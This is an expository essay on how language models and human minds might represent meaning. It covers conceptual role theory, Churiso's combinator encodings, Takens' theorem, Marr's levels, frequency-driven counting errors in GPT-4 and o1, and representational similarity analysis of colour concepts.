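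Churiso also found encodings for logic, the Obama family's relationships, lists and trees. To encode recursion, the ability of a procedure to call itself, it had to find a function Y for which Y f gives the same result as f (Y f). From facts about strings with up to four a's, it learned to recognise any number of a's followed by the same number of b's, but it is not guaranteed to reject every other string.

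This shows that such learning is possible, but not that language models do it. Churiso is given clean facts, already divided into symbols, and its exhaustive search probably takes exponentially longer as the number of symbols grows. Piantadosi doesn't offer it as an account of how people search. He explains how a neural network could run S and K using Paul Smolensky's 1990 method for storing tree structures in vectors. However, he didn't train a network, and he left the learning to future work. He also notes that changing one fact can completely change the best encoding, and suspects that every system capable of expressing all computations has this problem. That is a difficulty for neural networks, which learn through many small adjustments.

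Showing that concepts could be learned is enough to answer part of Jerry Fodor's argument about learning. Fodor thought that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses, and that a hypothesis about a new basic concept would already have to contain that concept. He concluded that nearly all our concepts, including "carburetor", are innate. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) reply that a concept can consist of parts that are not concepts, much as a text file consists of bits rather than smaller text files. They concede that this doesn't answer Fodor's later argument, from 2008, that people cannot learn even complex concepts. To answer that argument, they need a different account of what it is to have a concept.

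Piantadosi also applied Churiso to the brown cow problem, in which the role of "brown cow" seems to include danger although the roles of "brown" and "cow" do not. He gave the program the facts that cows are not dangerous, that brown is not dangerous and that brown cows are dangerous, and it found an encoding that satisfied all three. The danger can be part of the role of "dangerous", so the roles of "brown" and "cow" need not change. But he doubts that memory works this way, because anyone who learned that brown cows were harmless would have to rebuild a concept instead of correcting a fact. He would prefer to store facts about the world separately, and so accepts the distinction between meaning and belief that Quine rejected.

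### Exchanging true and false

Suppose we add a fourth function, OR = λp.λq.p TRUE q, to Church's TRUE, FALSE and AND, and someone shows you how the four interact but hides their names. If you find a set of names that fits, swapping TRUE with FALSE and AND with OR at the same time gives another set that fits. For example, "TRUE AND FALSE is FALSE" becomes "FALSE OR TRUE is TRUE", which is also correct, and the other seven facts about AND and OR stay correct too. Adding NOT doesn't settle which set is right, because "NOT TRUE is FALSE" becomes "NOT FALSE is TRUE", which is also correct.

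Both sets of names fit perfectly, so nothing in the interactions makes one of them right. In the Boolean encoding in Piantadosi's paper, for example, K is FALSE, whereas in Church's encoding the same function is TRUE. Similarly, an electronic AND gate becomes an OR gate if you read the low voltage as 1 and the high voltage as 0. To determine what a symbol stands for, relations alone would at least have to distinguish truth from falsehood, and in this system they do not.

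More relations can rule out the exchange. "If … then", as logicians use it, is false only when the first part is true and the second false. The exchange would turn it into a combination that is true only when the first part is false and the second true, and English has no ordinary word for that. The exchange therefore fails in a vocabulary that contains "if" but not this counterpart. Real vocabularies are large and asymmetrical, so complete exchanges may well be rare. But asymmetry only gives each symbol a unique position in the network of relations, without connecting that position to anything outside the network.

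A very small amount of outside information would also break the symmetry. If we knew that the function for "Snow is white" was λx.λy.x, that function would have to be TRUE, and we could then tell AND from OR. People constantly provide this kind of information, because they mostly assert what they believe. Some of it presumably reaches language models, since their training text contains far more assertions that snow is white than denials.

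Sometimes the symmetry does no harm. Churiso learned about magnetism from facts about which of four objects attract each other, and sorted the objects into two types. Given just one more fact, that a new object attracts a negative one, it classed the new object as positive and predicted its other interactions. The facts would all remain true if positive and negative were exchanged throughout, which is harmless because those names are a convention. But exchanging truth and falsehood can be dangerous, because someone who takes a false "no cars are coming" to be true could walk into traffic.

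Piantadosi acknowledges that his theory leaves out perception and action, and he discusses Block's proposal to add reference as a second factor. He is less troubled by Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, which he suspects may show only how people use the word "meaning".

### Recovering a system from one measurement

Text reflects only a small part of what goes on in the people who write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare it to a projection, roughly like the shadow of a solid object, and point out that a projection can contain a surprising amount of information if you watch it over time.

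A pendulum is a simple example. Its state consists of a position and a velocity. You can't predict its motion from position alone, because at the lowest point it may be moving left or right. But if it was on the left a moment ago, it must be moving right. Two successive positions can therefore replace a position and a velocity. If you plot each position against the one a quarter of a cycle earlier, the points form a closed loop, as they do when you plot position against velocity.

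"Geometry from a Time Series", a 1980 paper by Norman Packard and colleagues, showed that this trick can work for much more complicated systems. A year later the mathematician Floris Takens proved that if a system's states form a space of d dimensions, 2d + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are almost always enough to reconstruct it. The pendulum's loop has one dimension, so by this theorem three measurements are almost always enough, although two will do for the pendulum.

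The theorem requires that the present state completely determine the next one, that the states change smoothly and stay within bounds, and that the measurement depend smoothly on the state without any special symmetry. Recording the pendulum's height instead of its position leads to the same difficulty as with TRUE and FALSE. However long you watch, you can't tell which side the pendulum is on, because swings to the left and to the right produce the same heights.

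Text doesn't meet most of these conditions. Tokens are discrete, so they don't vary smoothly. Many people wrote the training data, and they were reacting to events and to each other, so there is no single system whose present state determines what comes next. A person's state of mind must have an enormous number of dimensions, whereas most texts are short. People also know many things that rarely affect what they write.

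Even when the theorem applies, the reconstruction preserves which states lead to which but may not preserve the distances between them. Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence about language models concerns distances, and the theorem gives no reason to expect these to match. The theorem fits better with the older idea of conceptual role, in which a thought's role depends on what it leads to.

Piantadosi and Hill offer the theorem only as an analogy. They say it at least illustrates that there may be no simple way to intuit what a system could learn about mental states from text, which seems right. They also compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. But one can learn little about how gravity changes with distance from a single, nearly circular orbit, and Newton tested his law by comparing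 the moon's motion with that of falling objects on Earth.

### AlphaFold's missing zinc

Piantadosi and Hill also cite AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Some proteins hold a zinc ion. They say AlphaFold was trained without zinc ions, but it often gets the ion's location exactly right and places the surrounding parts of the protein correctly. Other proteins fold only in combination with copies of themselves. AlphaFold was trained on single copies, but its predictions often imply the right number of copies and their arrangement.

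The example shows that a network can pick up traces of things missing from its training data. However, AlphaFold learned from protein shapes that scientists had measured in the laboratory, and a protein that was bound to zinc when it was measured has a gap of the right size for it. Language models have no such measurements of the thoughts behind the text. A correct shape also doesn't show that anything inside AlphaFold represents zinc, and researchers would have to examine its internal states to find out.

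### Translation without a dictionary

In 2017, language software commonly gave each word one fixed vector, based on the words that tended to occur near it. That year, Guillaume Lample and colleagues took vectors that came from separate texts in two languages and looked for a rotation that would align one set with the other. A word's translation should then be among its nearest neighbours from the other language. Piantadosi and Hill report that the method translated effectively with no prior information about which words corresponded.

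An example with three words shows why this can work. Suppose that "sea" and "ship" are 2 units apart, "sea" and "salt" are 3 apart, and "ship" and "salt" are 4 apart, and that three words in an unknown language are also 2, 3 and 4 units apart. Only one way of pairing them with the English words makes all the distances match. If two of the distances were equal, two pairings would match, and the distances alone would not show which was correct.

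Laakso and Cottrell could compare concepts across networks only because the networks had received the same colours. Lample's method needs neither a shared stimulus nor a shared vocabulary, so it strengthens the case that two systems can have similar concepts by virtue of their internal relations. But the distances between words presumably agree across the two languages because the people who wrote the texts live in the same world and write about the same things. The method also matches words only with other words, so someone who knew neither language could use it to line up the two vocabularies and still not know what any of the words referred to.

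If a model has learned the relations between concepts from text, a few examples might be enough to settle what the words refer to. In Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick's 2021 study, GPT-3 could name colours from their numerical codes after seeing a few examples. Piantadosi and Hill take this to suggest that the model already had the right relations between colour concepts. The examples served the same purpose as finding out which function stands for TRUE, although a numerical code for red provides little contact with the colour itself.

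### What an ant's behaviour implies

A desert ant wanders in search of food and then heads straight back to its nest. It does this by tracking the direction and length of each stage of its journey, a method called path integration. Charles Darwin described the method in 1873 while trying to explain how people in northern Siberia found their way. *Finding the Way with a Noisy Brain* calls it arguably the simplest navigation strategy that requires a neural representation of space.

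*Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience* (Piantadosi and Gallistel, 2024) gives conditions under which an animal's behaviour logically requires its nervous system to contain a particular structure. Under these conditions, if an ant can determine how far it is from its nest, its nervous system must contain a structure isomorphic to the natural numbers. If the ant searches for the nest in the right place, its nervous system must contain a structure isomorphic to two-dimensional coordinates under addition. Two structures are isomorphic if their elements correspond one to one and every operation in one has a counterpart in the other that gives the corresponding result.

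Suppose an ant leaves its nest and walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north. If it had walked north first and then east, it would be in the same place and would have to take the same way home. So the two walks must leave it in states that are equivalent for getting home, while walks that end in different places must leave it in different states. The states therefore correspond to places. Each further step must also change the state in the way that it changes the place, or the ant would get lost the next time it moved. If places are written as coordinates, a step changes them by addition: (3, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4).

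This reasoning assumes an ant that never makes a mistake, however far it goes. Real ants have a limited range and their errors add up, so they need the structure only approximately. The reasoning also leaves open how the nervous system stores the coordinates, since a distance and an angle would work just as well. Piantadosi and Gallistel suggest narrowing the candidates by physical considerations, such as how much energy each would use. The exchange problem also returns, because all the sums remain correct if east and west are swapped. Only the ant's actual movements make (3, 4) stand for a place to the north-east rather than the north-west.

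Behaviour can sometimes prove that a structure exists, so Piantadosi and Hill's claim that only examination of internal states can reveal meaning looks too strong, at least if some meaning consists in structure of this kind. But the informal argument would apply equally to an ant with one of Block's lookup tables in its head, with an entry for every possible walk. The entries for walks that end in the same place would form a group, and the groups would correspond to coordinates. A researcher would still have to study the ant's nervous system to find out whether it adds or looks things up.

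Researchers can also infer too much from behaviour. Many have assumed that an animal needs a map of the whole area to take shortcuts it has never travelled before. In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) built an artificial neural network that navigates without such a map, using path integration and a bank of independent landmark memories.

Proving something about a system's internal states from its behaviour requires an exact description of that behaviour. Geometry provides one for the ant, because there is one right way home after any walk. Piantadosi and Gallistel also apply their approach to a system that processes strings of symbols, which has exact rules too. Experiments on language models have used the models' answers to recover part of the structure of their internal states, but only as a statistical match. Most words lack the exact description that a proof would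 need. For example, nobody has written down what counts as correct use of "postage stamp" in every possible conversation.

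## Why research on minds and research on models might help each other

We can describe exactly how an ant finds its way home, but we have no exact description of most of what people and language models do, so researchers have to infer what goes on inside them from incomplete evidence. Cognitive scientists have been doing this with people for about seventy years, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) that their methods should work for models too. Other researchers hope that models will help explain people.

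### Three aims

It is easy to run together three aims here: understanding models, explaining people, and testing the methods of cognitive science.

Methods and findings from psychology can help researchers understand models even if models don't resemble people, as long as they lead to correct conclusions about the models. For example, psychologists have found that thinking out loud makes people worse at some tasks, such as recognising faces or picking up the rules of an artificial grammar. Ku and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which writing out their reasoning also made models worse at similar tasks. The human research showed where to look for a weakness in models, and it would have been sensible to look there even if the weakness turned out to have a quite different cause in models.

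Using a model as a theory of human cognition is much more demanding, because the model has to do what people do in the way they do it, at least in the respects the theory is about. A model that predicts how long people take to read a sentence through a process unrelated to how people read may be useful for planning experiments, but it doesn't explain reading.

Testing a method requires a case where the right answer is already known. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) adapted a technique that psychologists use to infer people's priors, the probabilities they give to possible answers before seeing any evidence. Before applying the technique to a language model, the researchers checked that it could recover a prior they had chosen from artificial data generated with that prior. Researchers can't give a person a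 known prior to run the same check. A trained language model falls between these two cases, because researchers can read all its internal states but only partly understand them. The comparison of models' choices in a word task with their hidden states was a test of this kind. It leaves open whether the same method would do better or worse with people.

Piantadosi and Hill's argument mainly supports using cognitive science to understand models. If meaning depends on how internal states relate to each other, then looking for it "in learning models—or brains" means looking for those relations, and psychologists have been mapping relations between people's concepts since at least 1970. The argument also gives some support to testing methods on models, because a method that finds meaning in one kind of system might find it in the other.

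Conceptual role theory gives little support for treating models as theories of human cognition, although Piantadosi and Hill lean toward that view when they write that the models' internal geometries approximate those of people. According to the theory, a concept's meaning depends on its role, and very different mechanisms could fill the same role. A model could therefore share your concept of a postage stamp and reveal almost nothing about how your brain produces it.

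### Marr's levels of analysis

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which we can study any system that processes information. One of his examples was a cash register.

The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds, and addition suits a shop because it has properties we expect of a bill, such as a total that doesn't depend on the order of the items. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses. To add 89 and 12, a register could use decimal digits, starting on the right and carrying a 1 whenever a column reaches ten. It could also use binary digits and compute 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, which could be gears or a silicon chip.

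He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example of claims about a language model at each level:

| Level | Cash register | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computational | It adds prices | It completes sentences grammatically |
| Algorithmic | It adds decimal digits from the right and carries | It finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb form |
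| Implementation | Gears or a chip do this | A particular set of artificial neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural |

A customer who sees only correct totals can't tell whether a cash register adds in decimal or binary, but errors can reveal the difference. If the carrying mechanism broke, a decimal register would give 91 for 89 + 12, while a binary one would give 85 (1010101 in binary). Psychologists rely on errors and response times for much the same reason, and Ku and colleagues recommend using them to study the algorithms of language models, especially closed ones.

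Findings at one level also narrow the possibilities at the others. Knowing the problem rules out algorithms that wouldn't solve it, and knowing the hardware rules out algorithms it couldn't run. But even complete knowledge of the parts may not be enough to explain how a system behaves. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain the worm's behaviour, as He, Achterberg and colleagues point out.

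Marr's scheme needs care when applied to a language model because it could describe either the training process or the trained network. For the training process, the problem is to reduce prediction errors, and the algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Engineers chose both, so both are known. For the trained network, Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that one can always say that the vectors are the representations and that running the network is the algorithm. This is true but trivial, and an informative answer has to specify what the vectors represent and what the network does with that information.

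The levels are also harder to separate in a neural network than in a cash register. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and that some researchers doubt whether every aspect of human behaviour can be explained by a problem it solves.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known analysis of language models at the computational level. Autoregression means predicting the next word from the words before it. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system shaped by this task should keep traces of it even when people use the system for something else, much as our backs hurt because our skeleton evolved for walking on four legs.

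Biologists often predict an animal's abilities from how it lives. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, so they should have good spatial memory. They do outperform scrub jays, a related species that depends much less on buried seeds, on tests of spatial memory.

For language models, McCoy and colleagues predicted that accuracy would depend on how common the correct answer is as a piece of text, even in tasks where this should be irrelevant. They derived the prediction from Bayes' rule:

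P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the question, and the second how probable the answer is in general. If a model could estimate the fit perfectly, only one answer to a counting problem would have a fit above zero, and the second factor wouldn't matter. In practice the estimate will be slightly uncertain. As an invented example, suppose there are 29 letters, "29" fits better than "30" by 6 to 4, and "30" is four times as common in text. Then "30" scores higher, with 4 × 4 = 16 against 6 × 1 = 6, and the model gets the count wrong. With 30 letters and the same uncertainty, "30" scores 24 against 4, and the model gets it right.

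In 2023, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of between 1 and 100 letters or words to count, with 30 lists of each length. Ku and colleagues report that its accuracy was 97% when there were 30 letters and 17% when there were 29. List length can't explain this difference, since longer lists are harder to count. In the letter task, GPT-4's accuracy also had a stronger rank correlation with how often a number appears in web text (0.88) than with the size of the number (0.76).

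The same thing happened with a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumble of words. Its mistakes tended to make the text more probable. For example, it changed "otters" to "others" in a message about the need to "collaborate with otters for sustainable impact".

McCoy and colleagues argued that some answers are harder for a language model than others, and that the training objective helps to predict which. They were not claiming that models can't count or decode ciphers.

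### What later models do

A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested OpenAI's o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. o1 did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. Because o1 was expensive to run, the team skipped tasks with large datasets, including the counting experiment.

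In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four newer models to count the items in lists of cities, chemicals, names, addresses, phone numbers or emojis. They varied the range of list lengths because models tend to answer with round numbers, which fits the earlier finding about GPT-4. Accuracy also depended on the kind of item. It differed by 41 percentage points between the best and worst categories for OpenAI's o3, but by only 6 for Kimi K2. The differences remained when the lists were equally long in tokens. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that language models only approximate algorithms, since the accuracy of a real counting algorithm would not depend on what it counts.

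Counting the letters in a word is a somewhat different task, because a model receives tokens rather than letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word.

Newer open models are much better at a related task, finding the length of a word or a random string. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) measured accuracies of 70%, 88% and 96% for versions of Qwen 3.5 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The remaining errors depended more on how the text was split into tokens than on how familiar it was. When models answered without written reasoning, they gave the correct length for 98% of English words that were a single token and 46% of those split into six or more. Although random strings are much rarer in training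 data than English words, they were easier, probably because tokenizers cut them into smaller pieces.

The difference between 97% and 17% is therefore a fact about GPT-4 in 2023. None of these later studies repeated the comparison between 29 and 30, and none tested the strongest models of late 2026. They do support the more general idea that a model's errors have a pattern, which comes partly from how engineers built and trained it.

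### Does the training objective reveal meaning after all?

Piantadosi and Hill include the training objective among the things that can't determine what a model means, yet McCoy and colleagues used it to predict errors that had surprised other people. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the predictions are about behaviour and leave the model's internal states almost entirely open. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave roughly like a system that computes the two factors in Bayes' rule, and they explicitly don't claim that it computes them.

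The training objective may explain why GPT-4 answered "30" when counting a list of 29 letters, but we can't infer from it whether GPT-4 represented 29 as a prime number, as one less than 30, or as just another token. Many different internal states would produce the same bias.

Cheng and colleagues provide further evidence that the objective of predicting the next token leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. They gave small versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 random strings of letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted them. The strings contained no evidence favouring any of the 26 possible answers, but each model clearly preferred some answers, and these preferences differed between models. All the models had learned to predict the next token, so that objective can't explain the differences between them, though differences in their training data might. Cheng and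 colleagues stress that the prior they infer is a summary of behaviour, not something they found stored in the model.

The embers research counts against the strongest version of Piantadosi and Hill's claim, that nothing about a model's meanings follows from how it was made. McCoy and colleagues predicted a bias towards "30" over "29" from the training objective and the frequency of words on the internet. If the role of "29" includes being the answer to questions about 29 things, this bias distorts that role. The result does not rule out the weaker claim that the objective and the data seldom determine a model's conceptual roles.

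### Linking hypotheses and the four stages

Psychologists measure things like response times and ratings, but a language model produces probabilities and vectors. Using a model to explain people therefore requires a linking hypothesis, which is an assumption about which quantity in the model corresponds to which human measurement. In their August 2026 paper, Shah and colleagues build a four-stage framework around linking hypotheses and illustrate it with a well-known reasoning test.

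In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a person sees a grid of shapes with one missing and picks the shape that completes the pattern. Taylor Webb and colleagues turned the shapes into digits that a language model can read. A very simple version might have the rows 1 2 3, 2 3 4 and 3 4 ?, with 5 as the answer. In outline, the four stages are:

1. Adapt the task. The digits have to preserve the relations between the shapes, or the model will be solving a different problem.
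2. Choose a linking hypothesis. The simplest is that the model's choice of answer corresponds to a person's choice.
3. Compare the model with people, looking at which problems each gets wrong and not only at the average score.
4. Compare several models, or altered versions of one model, to find out which features are necessary for the match.

Shah and colleagues think Webb's team mainly showed that a match is possible. Later studies went on to the fourth stage by varying the models, prompts and problem formats.

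Researchers could link a model to people without asking it for its choice. They could check whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability, and therefore a lower surprisal, than the wrong ones, or whether its internal states encode the relation between the rows. For models that write out their reasoning, the number of tokens might correspond to a person's response time. McCoy and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they took o1's longer reasoning as a sign of greater difficulty.

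Each of these assumptions can fail. A model's choice may depend on the wording of the prompt, and similarities between internal states depend on which layer the researcher examines. Written reasoning may leave out what caused the answer, and researchers can sometimes read the answer from the hidden states before the reasoning begins. Shah and colleagues warn that a good match under one linking hypothesis may disappear under another. The claim that a model reasons as people do is therefore incomplete unless researchers also explain how they compared the two.

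### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Different mechanisms can do the same job, as mechanical calculators and computer chips both add. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and it is the most serious difficulty for using language models as theories of human cognition. In Marr's terms, a model may solve the same problem as a person but use a different algorithm.

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin pointed out in 2023 that a model that works the way people do should behave the way they do, but a model that behaves like people may not work like them. Similarly, a total of 101 on a cash register does not prove that the machine uses decimal digits.

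Shared errors are better evidence than shared successes, but they are not decisive either. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 judged probabilities. The probabilities that something happens and that it doesn't should add up to 1, and more complicated combinations of events obey similar rules. GPT-4's judgments broke these rules systematically, in a pattern that resembled people's. This could mean that GPT-4 arrives at its judgments as people do, or that it learned to imitate the human judgments in its training text.

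Language models also learn very differently from people. They train mostly by predicting tokens in a fixed collection of text, whereas children move around, touch things and talk to people who respond. Researchers can save copies of a model during training and compare its progress with a child's, but two learning curves can have the same shape for different reasons. It is also unclear which people a model should match. Researchers usually compare models with the average person, but a theory that fits the average may not fit any individual.

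These objections matter a great deal for research that aims to explain people, and the replies to them amount to advice on how to collect better evidence. Research that aims only to understand models is little affected, because a method can show how a model counts whether or not people count the same way.

Matching behaviour can support a theory without proving it, but the support is weaker when many other mechanisms would produce the same match. Any working cash register gives 101 for 89 + 12, so that answer doesn't help identify the algorithm. If a broken register gives 91, that is good evidence that it works on decimal digits, because few other designs would fail in that way. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend tests for which rival theories predict different results, and value a model more if it matches people on many related tasks. Psychologists have always had to reason this way,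 because nobody can directly observe the algorithm in a human head either.

With models, researchers can also go beyond behaviour by removing or altering a component and seeing whether the resemblance to people disappears. One technique, activation patching, replaces some of a model's internal states with others. Because models learn differently from people, researchers can also change the training. The BabyLM challenge asks teams to train models under limits inspired by child development. If a model became more like a child when its training became more like a child's, that would be better evidence than a similarity between two curves.

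The replies are reasonable, but the last one provides only part of what a theory of human cognition needs. Interventions can establish how the model works, but showing that people work the same way also requires evidence of the same mechanism in people, where such interventions are rarely possible.

### Cognitive interpretability

In 2025 some of this research gained a name, cognitive interpretability, and its own workshop, *CogInterp* at NeurIPS. The organisers define the field as the study of the processes that lie between a model's behaviour and its individual components. Tests of behaviour show whether a model can do something, while mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, often deals with single neurons or small circuits. The organisers want descriptions in between, roughly at Marr's algorithmic level, of how a model performs a task, much as a psychologist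 might describe how people do mental arithmetic without mentioning neurons.

CogInterp's *Call for Papers* invited explanations of a model's behaviour in terms of biases and rules of thumb, accounts of the algorithms it uses, and studies of how its abilities develop during training. It also listed topics that might be out of scope, including tests that make no claim about a model's underlying process, studies of learning with no connection to cognitive theories, and experiments that use models to learn about the human mind. The programme is therefore meant for understanding models, not for using them as theories of people.

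Work on very narrow skills may also be out of scope. The organisers give the example of searching for neurons that respond to famous monuments. They would presumably want a study of how a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" to reveal something about a more complex ability, such as reasoning about places.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more specific goal, a long-term project to build "thought loggers" that would record a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and probabilities over time. He argues that it isn't enough to know which concepts are active in a system. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole sentence would not be enough, because a system that represents a war might be predicting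 it or trying to bring it about.

Chalmers compares the project to radical interpretation, a programme for interpreting people that the philosopher Donald Davidson set out in 1973. In a reply the next year, David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Nobody has ever known that much about a person, but researchers come much closer with an open-weight model.

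## Comparing the geometry of concepts in people and models

Psychologists have never had a physical description of a person as complete as the one Lewis imagined for Karl, so they use simpler evidence, such as people's answers when asked how similar two things are. The answers for many pairs form a pattern, and researchers can look for the same pattern in a language model.

### Second-order isomorphism

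Nothing in your head turns green when you think of grass. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that a representation need not resemble the thing it represents, and that the place to look for resemblance is in the relations. If two shapes are alike, their representations should be alike too, whatever the representations consist of. Shepard and Chipman called this a second-order isomorphism. (A first-order isomorphism would be a likeness between one thing and its own representation.)

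They tested the idea on the outlines of fifteen US states. People ranked all 105 pairs by how similar the two shapes were, once from the names alone and once while looking at the outlines. The two rankings agreed closely, so people's memories must have preserved much of how the shapes relate to each other, though the experiment doesn't show what form those memories take.

A model's states for "dog" and "cat" can be closer together than its states for "dog" and "bus", and researchers can compare these distances with people's judgments of how similar the concepts are. This is convenient for studying language models because it works even though the 4,096 numbers a model computes for "dog" don't resemble a dog or the activity in a person's brain when they think of one.

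### Drawing a map from ratings

Multidimensional scaling turns similarity ratings into a map on which similar things lie close together. Suppose people rate how similar dog, cat, car and bus are to one another on a scale from 1 to 9. They give 9 to dog–cat and car–bus, 2 to dog–car and cat–bus, and 1 to dog–bus and cat–car. Subtracting each rating from 10 gives distances of 1, 8 and 9. A computer then places four points arbitrarily and moves them until the distances between them fit these numbers as well as possible.

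No map fits these distances exactly. The distance from dog to bus (9) equals the distance from dog to car (8) plus the distance from car to bus (1), so the car would have to lie on a straight line between the dog and the bus. By the same reasoning, the bus would have to lie on a straight line between the cat and the car. The dog and the cat would then be at opposite ends of the same line, 17 apart instead of 1.

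Shepard found a way around this in 1962, and Joseph Kruskal improved it in 1964. *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes*, an early application of Kruskal's method, describes their work as a breakthrough in a line of research that began in 1938. Their version, nonmetric scaling, keeps only the order of the ratings. A rectangle 8 units long and 1 wide is then a perfect map, with the dog and the cat at one end and the car and the bus at the other. The long sides measure 8 and the diagonals about 8.06, so every pair is in the right order. Kruskal measured any remaining misfit with a quantity he called stress:

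stress = √( Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² )

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j on the map, and d̂ᵢⱼ is the nearest number that preserves the order of the ratings. The stress is zero for the rectangle. The map has no labelled axes and can be rotated freely, so the researcher has to notice that its long direction separates animals from vehicles.

### Representational similarity analysis

Comparing people with a model doesn't require a map. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, works on the similarities themselves:

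1. Choose a set of items. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
2. For each system, work out how similar the two items in every pair are.
3. Correlate the two lists of similarities.

With h for the human similarity of a pair, m for the model's, and a bar for the average over all pairs, the usual correlation is

r = Σ (h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √( Σ (h − h̄)² × Σ (m − m̄)² )

Suppose the third column of the example gives the cosines between a model's hidden states. The human average is 4 and the model's is 0.4.

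| Pair | Human rating (h) | Model cosine (m) | h − 4 | m − 0.4 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog–cat | 9 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| dog–car | 2 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| dog–bus | 1 | 0.2 | −3 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| cat–car | 1 | 0.3 | −3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| cat–bus | 2 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| car–bus | 9 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The products add up to 4.5. The squares of the human differences add up to 76 and the squares of the model's differences add up to 0.30, so r = 4.5 / √(76 × 0.30), or about 0.94.

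The high correlation of 0.94 comes entirely from the split between animals and vehicles. Among the four pairs that mix an animal with a vehicle, the correlation is exactly zero. The result could also easily be luck, since eight of the 24 ways to assign the four names to the human data give the same 0.94. Real studies use many more items, and in careful ones, researchers shuffle the names to see how high a correlation chance produces.

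The model's similarities can be computed from its hidden states, as in the example, or from its answers. To use answers, the researcher asks the model to rate pairs or choose between them, as a psychologist would ask a person, and builds the geometry from the replies. Papers often use the word "representation" for both. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic. Models agreed with people better on the ratings than on the distances between sentences, and the paper suggests that similar outputs may hide different representations. But the distances were computed from the same ratings, so they don't reveal anything about hidden states. They can show that models and people agree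 on average ratings while disagreeing about how the sentences relate.

### Colour and pitch

The CIELAB colour space maps how colours look to people. It gives each colour a position for lightness, one between red and green, and one between blue and yellow, and the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they appear. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared this space with the hidden states of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early language models trained only on text.

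They used a dataset in which 51 Americans had named 330 colour samples, so that each colour word had an average position in CIELAB. They kept the 18 most common words, which make 153 pairs, and converted the distances into similarities:

similarity = e^(−0.001 × distance²)

Two colours at a distance of 10 have a similarity of 0.90, which falls to 0.08 at a distance of 50 and practically zero at 100. The formula reflects an assumption from psychology that beyond a certain distance two colours just look different, and moving them further apart doesn't make them look any more different.

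In BERT's best layer, the correlation with colour space was 0.26 when the colour words appeared in randomly chosen sentences, and 0.24 in uniform ones such as "the skirt is red". The highest figure for any model was 0.33. These figures are Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently two lists order the same items and is usually lower than r; the dog and cat example has a τ of 0.64. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.26 means that for two randomly chosen pairs of colours, the model and the colour map give the same answer about which pair is more alike 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The match disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, so it was real but modest. FastText, a much simpler program that gives every word one fixed vector, reached 0.23. Piantadosi and Hill cite this study as showing that a text-trained model "can recover key geometry of color space", which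 somewhat overstates the result.

A second analysis of the same hidden states gave stronger evidence that they encode colour. A linear regression from the states to colour coordinates explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than the same regression on shuffled colours. This is compatible with the weaker result from representational similarity analysis, because a regression can pick out the few dozen dimensions that matter for colour, while representational similarity analysis counts every dimension, including those related to grammar or word frequency. However, a regression on counts of which words occur near each other did almost as well (70 to 72 points).

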